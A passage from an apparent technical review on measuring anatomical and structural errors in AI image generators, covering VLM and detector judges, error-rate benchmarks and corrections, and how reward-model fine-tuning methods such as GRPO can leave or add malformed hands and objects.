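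Expectation could also explain the errors on dynamic poses, since a high kick is less typical than standing still. But an explanation that covers both missed defects and false alarms is hard to test unless it predicts which will occur. It does so for counts, and the errors match the prediction by concentrating on the usual number, but nobody has tested it in the same way for poses.

The evidence for a badly placed threshold is strongest for the VLMs that rarely report defects. On SalArt-VQA, Qwen3.5-35B flagged only 20.6% of the defective images but chose the right description for 51.6%. Among the images it did not flag, it chose correctly about 47% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options. Choosing a description is easier than finding the defect unaided, because the correct option hints at where to look. Still, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the yes/no question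 measures willingness to report a defect as well as perception.

They also asked two VLMs to choose the description without seeing the image, to check whether the wording of the options gives the answer away. GPT-5.4 always answered that there was no image. Claude Opus 4.6 chose one of the ordinary options 67.9% of the time, but its choices were right for only 19.6% of images. Guessing from the text is therefore unlikely to explain Qwen3.5-35B's result, though the check didn't include that model.

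A different threshold would help a judge like GPT-5.4 only if the information it gets from an image distinguishes defective images from sound generated ones. The yes/no test used photographs, so it doesn't show whether this is true. Changing the threshold also wouldn't correct Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong descriptions. For the older models, the rendered-body test can't show whether they lack the information or just have an extreme threshold, because a VLM that called every body correct would score 50% in either case.

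SalArt-VQA's 119 spoiled images and their originals could provide a better test. For models that expose their probabilities, researchers could compare the probability of "yes" on the two versions of each image. If it was usually higher for the spoiled version while the written answers stayed the same, the problem would be the threshold. If the probabilities barely differed, moving the threshold wouldn't help, and the model would need better visual features or training on labelled defects. Labels might help, since the ArtifactLens method gets better results from the same kind of model with only a few hundred of them.

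## Counting structural errors in a generator's output

A developer who wants to know whether a new generator draws better hands than the old one needs to count the images with malformed hands. Average reward can't provide this count because preference scores have no natural zero, so an average can't be converted into a rate such as one image in five. Better lighting alone could also raise the average.

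Li and colleagues measured error rates and average rewards for the same generators. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on pairs of sound and malformed images, which cut the share of its images with anatomical errors from 41.7% to 29.3%. Its average scores from HPSv3, HPS v2.1, PickScore and Aesthetic Score fell, and only its ImageReward score rose. The lower scores may be fair, since the images may have got worse in other ways, but a developer who looked only at HPSv3 would have kept the original model, which made anatomical errors more often.

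### Ways of counting

The most direct method is to have people label each image as sound or faulty. They can also mark where the fault is. Annotators for *ImagenWorld* (2026) rated visual flaws from 1 to 5 and tagged the objects and regions with problems. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, had 29 participants click on the defects in 600 images and choose a reason for each. Each participant spent about 10 hours on this, and the team discarded the data of six who failed its reliability checks.

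Trained defect detectors and VLM judges are much cheaper than human raters, but they also make errors. *TerraVis* (2026) describes an automated judge that gave the top score to a FLUX.2-dev image of children with distorted hands and arms, although three people had all given it the lowest. Human raters aren't perfect either, and their ratings of another image in the same study ranged from 1 to 5.

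In a side-by-side comparison, a person or a VLM chooses the more plausible of two images for the same prompt. The judge doesn't have to decide how bad a hand must be to count as faulty. However, the result is only relative, and most of the hands in the winning generator's images may still be malformed.

### HAF-Bench

HAF-Bench, which Li and colleagues published in May 2026, uses Gemini 3 Pro to judge images both individually and side by side. It has 500 prompts, 100 in each of five categories: individual body parts, meaningful hand gestures, contact between parts of one body, contact with objects, and full-body poses.

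For single images, the measure is the anatomical error rate (AER):

AER = images judged to contain an anatomical error / all images judged

An image with one fused finger counts the same as an image with three malformed people. The AER was 0.417 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.873 for SDXL, an older open generator. On 1,250 other prompts, from categories such as dance, acrobatics and film, FLUX.1-dev's AER was 0.223, so the rate depends heavily on the prompts.

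For side-by-side comparisons, the measure is the relative superiority index (RSI):

RSI = (wins + ties) / (losses + ties)

Suppose a tuned generator beats the original on 200 prompts, loses on 100 and ties on 200. Its RSI is 400/300, or 1.33. If it won on 100, lost on 50 and tied on 350, it would still win twice as often as it lost, but its RSI would be 450/400, or 1.13. With no ties at all, the same two-to-one ratio would give an RSI of 2.

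An RSI is therefore hard to interpret without the number of ties. The best RSI that Li and colleagues report for a tuned version of FLUX.1-dev is 1.17. That could mean 54% wins and 46% losses, or about 15% wins, 85% ties and no losses.

Eleven people also judged images from the benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with them in 82% of cases. This figure pools the yes/no answers with the side-by-side choices, and some of the agreement would occur by chance. The human raters found errors in 97.5% of SDXL's images. If they and the judge had each flagged images at the same rates but independently of each other, they would have agreed on 85% of SDXL's images. For FLUX.1-dev, where the human rate was 45.2%, chance agreement would be only 51%.

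### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A judge's mistakes change the measured rate in a predictable way. Let p be the true share of faulty images. Sensitivity is the share of faulty images that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound images that it clears. Then

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on SalArt-VQA are close to a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.50. If 20% of a generator's images are faulty, a model with those rates would flag 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.50, or about 60%, of all the images as faulty.

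If we know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, we can solve the equation for p:

p = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 500 images, the observed rate of 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Dividing by 0.49 raises that to about 4.5 points for the corrected rate.

Comparisons between generators are more robust than the rates themselves. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both generators, then

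difference in observed rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true rates

As long as the first factor is positive, the better generator has the lower observed error rate, but the gap between observed rates is smaller than the gap between true rates. In the illustration, halving a generator's true error rate from 20% to 10% would lower its observed rate only from 60% to 55%.

The ranking can reverse if the judge's accuracy differs between generators. Suppose the better generator has an unusual style, and the judge correctly passes only 40% of its error-free images. Its observed error rate would then be 64%, higher than the other generator's 60%, although it makes half as many errors.

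The illustration is probably too pessimistic for HAF-Bench. If the human labels are correct and the judge is equally accurate on both generators, we can use the rates for FLUX.1-dev and SDXL to solve for the judge's sensitivity (about 0.89) and specificity (about 0.98). These values are rough, since sampling error alone could lower the specificity to 0.94. They also predict an AER of 25.7% for a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned for better anatomy, but the judge reported 28.9%.

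The instructions may explain the high specificity. They tell Gemini 3 Pro to flag only severe and obvious errors, to ignore background figures, and to answer "No" when unsure.

### MagicMirror

*MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, September 2025) introduced a much larger set of human labels. Annotators labelled 343,269 of the images generated from 50,000 prompts, nearly half of which were written by Pick-a-Pic users. They first marked each image as normal or faulty, then chose a category of fault and, for most categories, a subtype such as "hand structure deformity". They ignored any fault they couldn't identify within three seconds, so the labels cover only fairly conspicuous faults.

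About 49% of the images were faulty. The rate ranged from 37.0% for FLUX.1-dev to 60.4% for Stable Diffusion 3, with Midjourney v6.1 at 42.1% and Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 58.5%. Malformed hands appeared in 32% of the faulty images.

The team used these labels to train MagicAssessor, a defect detector based on the 7-billion-parameter VLM Qwen2.5-VL. Training had two stages:

1. **Worked examples.** The model learned from 1,294 images with written explanations. People described each fault, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into step-by-step reasoning.
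2. **Reinforcement learning.** The team then trained the model's answers with GRPO, on images drawn from a set of 325,238.

The reward for an answer was

R = c × (8 × format + 4 × normal or faulty + 2 × category + 1 × subtype)

Each term in the brackets is a score between 0 and 1 for that part of the answer. The factor c is 1 if another language model classifies the reasoning as consistent with the final labels and 0 otherwise, so an answer whose reasoning contradicts its labels gets no reward.

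The choice of training images mattered more than these weights. Each batch was half normal images and half faulty ones, split equally between the four main categories of fault. Without this balance, the model flagged 97% of the faulty images, but only 53% of its flags were correct, barely better than flagging everything. The team also added images of correct hands so that the model wouldn't learn to flag every image with a hand.

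The table shows how common each category was among the faulty images and how well MagicAssessor detected it. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

| Category | Share of faulty images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human anatomy | 61.5% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Interaction (overlap, position, lighting) | 36.6% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Object shape | 21.9% | 0.34 | 0.36 |
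| Animal anatomy | 13.8% | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The trained model judged whether an image was faulty with a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.64. Given the numbers of normal and faulty test images, its specificity was about 0.82. The same calculation gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a recall of 0.80 but a specificity of only 0.37. Reinforcement learning helped with the categories but not with the yes/no answer, on which a version trained only by imitating labelled examples did about equally well.

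MagicBench applies MagicAssessor to images from 800 new prompts for people, animals and objects. Wang, Hu and colleagues noticed that some generators hid difficult parts such as hands, or left out the subject altogether, so they ask for the complete subject in each prompt and count an image as faulty if the subject is missing. By contrast, a checklist in *Mage-Flow* (2026) gives full marks for hands when no hand is visible, so a generator could raise its score by hiding hands.

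MagicBench reports scores out of 100, which the table converts into the percentage of images with each fault:

| Generator | Human anatomy | Animal anatomy | Object shape | Interaction | Any fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-1 | 55.0 | 51.0 | 8.6 | 18.5 | 36.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 54.0 | 55.5 | 10.4 | 15.3 | 37.8 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 55.9 | 59.3 | 12.2 | 21.0 | 40.6 |
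| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 60.7 | 62.5 | 17.4 | 20.9 | 45.2 |
| SDXL | 67.7 | 61.0 | 25.7 | 24.0 | 50.6 |
| Janus-Pro | 77.9 | 67.3 | 19.2 | 25.9 | 54.7 |

GPT-image-1's lead over FLUX.1-dev is well within sampling error. The gap between FLUX.1-dev and SDXL exceeds sampling error and is probably larger than measured. Correcting for MagicAssessor's sensitivity and specificity on its test set would give rates of about 43% for FLUX.1-dev and 71% for SDXL. The object figures are the least reliable, because about two thirds of MagicAssessor's object flags were wrong on the test set.

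The number of people in the image affects the error rate even more than the generator does. Seedream 3.0 drew faulty human anatomy in 7% of images with one person, 74% with two and 96% with a group. For GPT-image-1 the rates were 16%, 56% and 91%. If Seedream 3.0 had drawn each of two people independently, with the same 7% chance of an error, only about 14% of the two-person images would have been faulty. Having to draw people smaller or in contact with each other may account for much of the difference.

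### Marking the distorted region

*Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, March 2025) introduced Distortion-5K, a dataset of 4,700 images of people. Three annotators outlined the distorted body parts in each image, and the team kept only the pixels that at least two had marked. Annotators could try odd-looking poses themselves, and they didn't mark a pose if a person could hold it naturally. They often disagreed about the type of fault, and 33% of the marked regions had no agreed type.

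The team's detector, ViT-HD, combines the image encoder from the VLM Qwen2-VL with a small network that predicts which pixels are distorted. Training used coarse patches first, then single pixels. On 400 test images, the detector located distorted regions with a pixel-level F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.899, compared with 0.716 when trained on pixels alone.

ViT-HD is less impressive at deciding whether an image has any distortion. It flagged 94.5% of the distorted images, and 83.0% of its flags were right. If 72% of the test images are distorted, as in the full dataset, ViT-HD also flagged about half of the undistorted ones. One likely reason is that a single pixel predicted as distorted is enough to flag the whole image.

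Ma, Cao and colleagues then used ViT-HD to test four generators on 500 prompts for images of people, and it flagged nearly half of the images as distorted. If ViT-HD flags half of all undistorted images, it could have flagged this many even if none were distorted. It is implausible that these generators produced no distorted images, so ViT-HD's false-alarm rate is probably lower on their images than on the test set. An expert checked 50 images per generator and found nearly 80% of the predictions correct. If one prediction in five is wrong and ViT-HD reports a rate of 50%, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

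ViT-HD also ranked Stable Diffusion 3.5 above FLUX.1-dev, but MagicMirror's human labels and MagicBench's results on human anatomy both put FLUX.1-dev ahead. The human labels are the stronger evidence because they don't depend on a detector.

The published error rates for FLUX.1-dev vary by more than a factor of two:

| Images | Judge | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dance, acrobatics, film and similar prompts | Gemini 3 Pro | 22.3% |
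| MagicMirror's dataset, all faults | People | 37.0% |
| HAF-Bench | Gemini 3 Pro | 41.7% |
| HAF-Bench | People | 45.2% |
| MagicBench, prompts for people | MagicAssessor | 54.0% |
| Ma, Cao and colleagues' benchmark | ViT-HD | More than 50% |

On HAF-Bench, replacing Gemini 3 Pro with human judges changed the rate by only 3.5 points. Using different prompts with the same judge changed it by 19 points. Rates from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared.

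### How common the faults are in 2026

There appears to be no published per-image rate of anatomical errors for a generator released in 2026. Several recent studies provide partial evidence.

In an August 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, most participants judged only 18 images of people or hands free of defects, compared with 136 images of objects and scenes. If the 600 images had the same mix of subjects as the full set of prompts, those 18 were only about 6% of the images of people and hands. But the prompts were deliberately complex, and the defects included a computer-generated look. The images came from unspecified versions of Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX.

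*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of models that both interpret and generate images, reports a much lower figure. Annotators flagged visible distortion or artifacts in 6% to 7% of the images a generator produced before further training. Hu and colleagues' participants had to search each image for defects, which likely led them to find more.

*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) compared generators on 48 prompts. Faulty geometry and garbled text were the two most common unprompted errors for every generator, including Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2. Among the candidate images for SalArt-VQA, Zhang and colleagues found the fewest conspicuous structural errors in those from Imagen 4, while Midjourney's errors were mostly in hands and limbs.

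*MPIE-Bench* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests ten image editors, including the newest commercial generators, on images of people in physical contact, such as hugging or wrestling. The editors received reference photographs of people and 2,500 instructions for combining them. Anatomy was scored in two ways. A VLM answered a checklist, and a separate program fitted 3D bodies to the image and measured how much of the human-looking area they failed to cover. An extra arm should remain uncovered, because each fitted body has only two. Both scores run from 0 to 1, with higher being better, and neither is the share of images with sound anatomy.

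| Editor | VLM checklist | 3D bodies | 3D bodies, images resized to 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| BAGEL | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The three commercial editors score far better than the older open ones, BAGEL and FLUX.1 Kontext, on the checklist, but hardly better on the 3D measure. Lin and colleagues favour the 3D measure because the VLM gave high marks to images with obviously fused limbs. On 170 difficult images, a version of the 3D measure agreed with human ratings better than the VLM did on all five anatomy questions, but its correlations were only 0.24 to 0.38, compared with 0.18 to 0.33 for the VLM. The 3D scores also rose by up to 0.13 when the team merely resized the images, so they partly reflect something other than anatomy.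 Neither measure is accurate enough to show how much the newest generators have improved, though their images still contain fused limbs where people touch.

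## What happens when these rewards steer a generator

Developers can steer a generator with a reward by keeping the highest-scoring of several samples, passing the reward's gradient back into the generator, or training the generator by reinforcement learning. With any of these methods, the share of malformed images can rise, stay the same or fall, depending on whether the reward model penalises them and what else it rewards.

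### Choosing the best of N samples

Best-of-n selection doesn't change the generator, so it only returns images the generator could already produce. It can make existing kinds of error more common but can't introduce new ones.

This happens when malformed images also tend to have a quality that the score rewards, and the effect grows as the developer selects from more samples. Suppose 20% of a generator's portraits have malformed hands, and these portraits score half a standard deviation higher on average because they are usually more vivid. If scores follow a normal distribution within each group, the highest-scoring portrait will be malformed a little over a third of the time with 16 samples, about 43% of the time with 64, and about half the time with 256.

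Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) tried the same three sample sizes with Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*. The images picked by BLIP-2, a network that matches images with text, got worse as the number of samples grew. Some of ImageReward's picks showed objects only partly in view, and some of CLIP's looked arguably less realistic at the larger sample sizes. These are impressions from a few example images, not counts, and the study was mainly about whether images match their prompts.

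### Passing gradients through the reward model

A preference reward model is a neural network, so a developer can calculate how its score would change if any pixel changed. The chain rule then gives the effect of each of the generator's weights:

effect of a weight on the reward = (effect of the image on the reward) × (effect of the weight on the image)

Xu and colleagues introduced one such method, ReFL, together with ImageReward. ReFL stops the denoising at a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished image directly from there, scores that prediction, and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score. DRaFT completes the denoising, scores the final image, and passes the gradient back through the last few steps.

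The gradient can point towards changes that none of the generator's samples contain. Hong and colleagues note that other researchers suspect this makes methods that use the gradient more prone to reward hacking.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on a 3D object generator in *Nabla-R2D3*. The rewards came from ordinary image scorers applied to rendered views of each object. To measure how well the generator kept its original abilities, the team used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of two sets of images are more alike. DDPO, an older reinforcement learning method, uses only the scores. Nabla-R2D3, the team's own method, uses reward gradients but aims to keep the generator close to its original distribution.

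| Method | Aesthetic Score after training on it | FID | HPS v2 after training on it | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.72 | 55 | 0.229 | 55 |
| DDPO | 4.54 | 173 | 0.222 | 70 |
| ReFL | 5.82 | 353 | 0.249 | 274 |
| DRaFT | 5.51 | 338 | 0.327 | 225 |
| Nabla-R2D3 | 6.44 | 218 | 0.279 | 131 |

ReFL and DRaFT raised the reward but moved the generator far from its starting point. DDPO moved it less but didn't raise the reward, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning causes less drift at the same reward. Nabla-R2D3 reached the highest Aesthetic Score with less drift than ReFL or DRaFT, which suggests that gradient access alone doesn't determine how far a generator drifts.

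### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

GRPO needs only the scores, so it also works with rewards that have no usable gradient, such as a count of detected objects. Since mid-2025, more than 200 papers have built on its use in image generators, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026).

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt. Flow-matching models normally turn a given starting noise into one fixed image, so the training procedure adds random noise along the way to make the images vary.
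2. The reward model scores each image.
3. The procedure turns each score into an advantage, which measures how far the image is above or below its group.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the denoising steps behind above-average images more likely and those behind below-average images less likely.

The advantage of image i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Limiting how much the probabilities can change in one update keeps training stable. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model.

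Suppose the prompt for the waving woman produces four images:

| Image | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid, six fingers | 0.31 | 1.63 |
| Sound | 0.29 | 0 |
| Sound | 0.28 | −0.82 |
| Dull, six fingers | 0.28 | −0.82 |

The mean reward is 0.29 and the standard deviation is about 0.0122. The update makes the vivid six-fingered image more likely, and makes the dull six-fingered image and one of the anatomically sound images less likely. It leaves the likelihood of the other sound image unchanged. The advantages of the two six-fingered images add up to 0.82, and those of the two sound images to −0.82, so this step favours malformed hands.

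In the standard version, every denoising step behind an image gets the same advantage, so the steps that drew the sixth finger are reinforced as strongly as the steps that set the lighting. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that the advantages would be the same if all the gaps between the four scores were ten times smaller.

### When a blind reward adds errors

The step above favours six fingers only because the most vivid image happened to have them. For the next prompt, the most vivid image may have a correct hand, and the update will then favour five fingers. The overall effect on hands depends on the average update over many prompts.

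In a simplified model of training, each update multiplies an image's probability by exp(η × advantage), where η is a small step size. If p is the share of malformed images, it changes by approximately

change in p ≈ η × p × (1 − p) × (average advantage of malformed images − average advantage of sound images)

If the reward doesn't detect malformed hands and nothing it rewards is correlated with them, malformed and sound images have the same average advantage, so training neither reduces nor increases the share of malformed images, p. If malformed images have an average advantage 0.5 higher than sound ones, p is 20% and the step size η is 0.1, one update raises p by about 0.8 percentage points.

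Rewarding any feature that tends to occur alongside anatomical errors can make those errors more common. Suppose half of a generator's portraits are vivid, and malformed hands appear in 30% of the vivid portraits and 10% of the dull ones, or 20% overall. If a reward for colour then made every portrait vivid, the overall rate would rise to 30%. If malformed hands were equally common in vivid and dull portraits, the same training would leave the rate at 20%.

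Training a generator on a scorer that ranks structurally sound images above flawed ones more often than not should reduce structural errors, at least at first. Based on the paired-test results, training on Grounding DINO or ORM should therefore slowly reduce these errors, while training on Aesthetic Score should add them. This prediction holds only if the test pairs resemble the generator's own output, and the relationship between score and structural errors may change as the generator changes.

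Training can also change how errors are distributed without changing their average rate. For example, a generator might draw malformed hands in 20% of its images before training. If training makes every sample for a prompt look like the highest-scoring one, and the score is unrelated to hands, about a fifth of prompts will produce malformed hands in nearly every sample, and the rest will produce almost none. The overall rate is still 20%, but a user who gets a malformed hand usually can no longer fix it by generating another image from the same prompt.

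### Training Janus-Pro with four rewards

Hong and colleagues trained the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, using four reward settings: HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM, and HPS with Grounding DINO. They planned each run to last three passes through the training prompts, or about 3,000 steps. They describe the method as reinforcement learning but don't name the algorithm.

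Training mostly improved the metrics closest to the reward. With the 1B model, HPS training raised HPS and Aesthetic Score but lowered the metrics that check whether the requested objects are present. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the score used as the reward, but human-preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores fell. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any setting. Under HPS training, the metrics began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps, so the team plotted only the first 1,200 steps for that reward.

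Steering with HPS produced vibrant, often over-saturated images, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Images from all four settings included warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged bodies, such as a human body with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues tracked these faults during training with their defect detector, ArtifactReward, which gives the probability that an image is free of artifacts. None of the four settings raised this score meaningfully for either model size.

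Two AI judges also rated the results. GPT-4o rated realism on the WISE benchmark, and another model rated faithfulness (how well the content matches reality) on EvalAlign. Higher scores are better on both, but the scales are different.

| Reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Faithfulness, 1B | Faithfulness, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.764 | 0.869 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.757 | 0.854 |
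| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.783 | 0.896 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 | 0.756 | 0.861 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.784 | 0.896 |

### Errors left in place and errors added

Hong and colleagues call the structural faults a form of reward hacking, which could mean either that training failed to remove errors the generator already made or that it caused new ones. Their results support the first interpretation much better than the second.

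The artifact score is good evidence that the errors remained, because it should have risen if any of the four rewards had strongly discouraged malformed objects. It didn't rise even under Grounding DINO and ORM, which ranked sound objects above malformed ones more often than the reverse in the paired test. Both scorers tied on most of those pairs, so their signal about structure may have been too weak to have an effect. The artifact score is only a rough measure, since the detector is wrong on about a fifth of the test pairs. But the faithfulness ratings also suggest that the errors remained, as none changed by more than 0.03. Training with ArtifactReward as an extra reward raised those ratings by 0.06 to 0.21, so they are sensitive enough to show a change.

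There is much less evidence that training added errors. The paper's main set of example images compares generators trained on ordinary rewards with generators that also had ArtifactReward in training. It doesn't include images generated from the same prompts before training. Even before this training, a defect detector flagged anatomical errors in 78% of Janus-Pro's images of people on MagicBench. Duplicated limbs would therefore be likely after training even if training had no effect on anatomy.

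For the 1B model, realism ratings rose under every reward, including from 0.355 to 0.452 under HPS. If HPS training did add structural errors to this model, other improvements more than made up for them in GPT-4o's ratings. For the 7B model, however, Hong and colleagues report that HPS training lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 but raised the aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653. That fits the definition of reward hacking, since the images became more attractive and less realistic.

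The fall in realism still doesn't show that hands or objects got worse, because over-saturated colour also makes a picture less realistic. The 7B model's faithfulness also fell by only 0.016 under HPS. Results for the two model sizes may differ because the small model had more to gain from any push towards clearer, more attractive pictures. Hong and colleagues report no repeated runs, so part of the difference could also be chance. They don't say whether the HPS results come from before or after the collapse in the training metrics.

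*Nabla-R2D3*, by Liu and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that fine-tuning can add errors, because it shows two animals before and after fine-tuning. The generator was trained for a long time on Aesthetic Score in one case and HPS v2 in the other, and both animals' feet became unnatural. Liu and colleagues say that training for too long makes the generator gradually forget natural shapes. But there are only two examples, chosen to illustrate failures, and a 3D generator may not fail in the same way as an image generator.

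In the same study, shapes from the generator trained with DRaFT had the Janus problem, in which views from different sides contradict each other. An image scorer could hardly be expected to detect this error, because each view may look fine on its own. Averaging the scores of separate views can therefore give an impossible body a high reward.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *E-GRPO*, found a different kind of unwanted change. They trained FLUX.1-dev with a version of GRPO that concentrates the random noise in the denoising steps where it affects the image most. For some prompts, including one for a jellyfish sleeping in a space station pod, the trained generator added unrequested human faces or humanoid shapes. They attribute the faces to biases in the reward models, but give no count and no comparison with the untrained generator.

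A stray face doesn't match the prompt, but it isn't necessarily a structural error. It could still raise the anatomical error rate, because only images with bodies can have anatomical errors. If a reward favours pictures of people, the trained generator may produce more people and therefore more malformed hands, even if it draws each hand as well as before. To tell whether a generator draws people worse or just draws more of them, researchers would need to report errors per person as well as per image.

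Counts of errors before and after training would be better evidence than examples. Li and colleagues found that training FLUX.1-dev on ordinary ranked pairs barely changed its rate of anatomical errors. They didn't use a reward model, but they did use the kind of preference data that reward models are trained on. An imperfect reward can even reduce errors, as Zhu and colleagues found when the ordinary OCR reward reduced malformed letters.

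### What Flow-GRPO changes in a generator

GRPO can correct a fault when the fault lowers the reward. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after training with Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to flow-matching models. The reward came from an object detector that checked whether the image had the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. Zhang and Liu generated 32 images for each of 553 prompts not used in training and applied the same checks.

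They wanted to know how much of the improvement the original generator could already have delivered with more attempts. If a generator succeeds on a prompt with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The answer depended on the skill:

| Skill | Correct on one attempt, before | Correct on one attempt, after | Attempts the original needs to match one from the trained model |
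|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 98% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 5 |
| Position | 16% | 94% | more than 128 |
| Colours of two objects | 37% | 79% | 8 |

For the first four skills, training mostly made the generator do reliably what it could already do sometimes. Position was different, because on 31 of the 100 position prompts the original generator never placed the objects correctly in 32 attempts at each. The trained generator placed them correctly 93% of the time on those prompts.

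Zhang and Liu attribute this to how GRPO learns. Within one prompt, an update can only shift probability between outcomes that the group contains. But the generator uses the same weights for every prompt, so successes on some prompts can repair a weakness that affects many others. They didn't measure the gradients that would confirm this explanation, though its predictions largely matched the results of their smaller training runs. In those runs, the generator first became more reliable at what it could already do, and only later began to solve prompts it had never solved.

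The study doesn't measure anatomy, and its only evaluation uses the same detector as the reward, but its logic still applies to hands. The generator learned to draw the right number of objects from a reward that counted them. Malformed hands are probably a weakness shared by many prompts, and most generators draw well-formed hands some of the time, so GRPO should have successes to learn from. But if the reward doesn't respond to hands, those successes earn nothing extra. When hands stay malformed after training with an ordinary reward, the cause is therefore more likely to be the reward than the training algorithm.

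A generator would learn nothing about malformed hands from a group of images in which every hand is malformed, even if the reward could detect them. If a difficult prompt yields a sound hand 5% of the time, a group of 8 images has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of containing no sound hand. A group of 24, the size Flow-GRPO used, has a 29% chance.

Training also made the images for each prompt more alike. The average difference between images from different seeds fell by about a third, from 0.36 to 0.24 on a measure based on the DINOv2 encoder. Part of this fall occurred because more images were correct, and correct images vary less than failed ones. Still, the reduced variety makes it more plausible that a malformed hand in an image the reward favours could spread to most of a prompt's samples.

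### Combining rewards

The usual defence against reward hacking is to train on several rewards at once, since an image that exploits one scorer may score lower on another. In the *E-GRPO* experiments, training FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2.1 alone raised its HPS score from 0.311 to 0.391 but lowered its CLIP score, which measures prompt match, from 0.388 to 0.355. Zhang and colleagues then added CLIP as a second reward, partly because training on HPS alone tends to produce over-saturated images. With both rewards, HPS still reached 0.382 and CLIP rose to 0.401, but the stray human shapes still appeared in some cases.

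Combining rewards also helped Janus-Pro. At both model sizes, HPS with Grounding DINO gave higher realism than either reward alone. T2I-R1, an earlier system that combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a visual question-answering model, scored higher still on realism, at 0.495 for the 1B model and 0.593 for the 7B model. But its faithfulness, the measure closest to structural soundness, was only 0.005 above the original for the 1B model and 0.037 for the 7B model.

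This would be expected if the scorers all miss the same errors. If none of the four scores drops when a hand has a sixth finger, their sum won't drop either. If each scorer responds slightly to malformed hands, adding the scores may strengthen that signal, but the effects of other image features also add up and can still outweigh it.

Kim and colleagues tried a more cautious combination that subtracts a penalty when the scorers disagree:

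combined reward = average reward − λ × variance of the rewards

Suppose two scorers give an image 0.9 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.09, so with λ = 1 the combined reward is 0.51. If both scorers give a six-fingered portrait 0.8, the variance is zero and the combined reward stays at 0.8. The penalty helps when only one scorer misses a fault, but not when they all do.

In Kim and colleagues' human evaluation, a generator trained by reinforcement learning on their full method matched prompts much better but had somewhat worse image quality. They suspect this happened because they tuned the reward on labels that mainly concerned prompt match.

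Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that weighted sums of rewards only partly suppress reward hacking. One reason they give is that the score a good image can reach varies by prompt, while existing methods use the same target for every prompt. The loss they discuss is this constant target minus the weighted sum of the rewards, so the target doesn't affect the gradient and can't bias training directly. Their argument makes more sense as a warning against training for too long, because once an image is as good as its prompt allows, any further rise in the score has to come from something other than quality.

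They also propose a better check than comparing average scores. The joint domination rate is the share of images that score higher than the original generator's on every reward, and the joint collapse rate is the share that score lower on every reward. Their own method is designed to improve all the rewards together, but its joint domination rate was 48% with two rewards and only 17% with four. If each reward rose or fell independently by coin toss, the rate would be 25% with two rewards and about 6% with four.

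These rates can show that one score rose at the expense of another, but not that an image has a fault none of the scorers penalises. For example, a portrait that became more vivid but gained a sixth finger could score higher than the original on all four rewards and count as a success.

### Penalising drift

A penalty for drift takes a different approach. It doesn't try to improve the reward, but limits how far the generator can go in pursuit of it. If training fully maximised the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the tuned generator would produce each image with probability

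p_tuned(image) ∝ p_original(image) × exp(r(image) / β)

Tuning therefore doesn't change the relative odds of two images with the same reward. If the reward doesn't depend on hands or anything connected with them, the tuned generator will draw malformed hands exactly as often as the original, whatever the penalty weight β.

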